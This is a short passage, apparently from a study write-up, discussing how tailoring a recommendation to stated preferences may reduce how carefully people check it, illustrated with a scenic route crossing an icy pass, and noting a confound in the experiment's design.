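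Some of this saving is real, because a recommendation that fits someone's preferences needs fewer changes. But people also needed some of the time they saved to check the recommendation against the requirements, which would have revealed every mistake. For example, if a planner asks a traveller about scenery and then suggests a scenic route, the traveller may be less likely to notice that it crosses an icy pass. The experiment can't separate the effect of being asked from the effect of getting a more personal recommendation.
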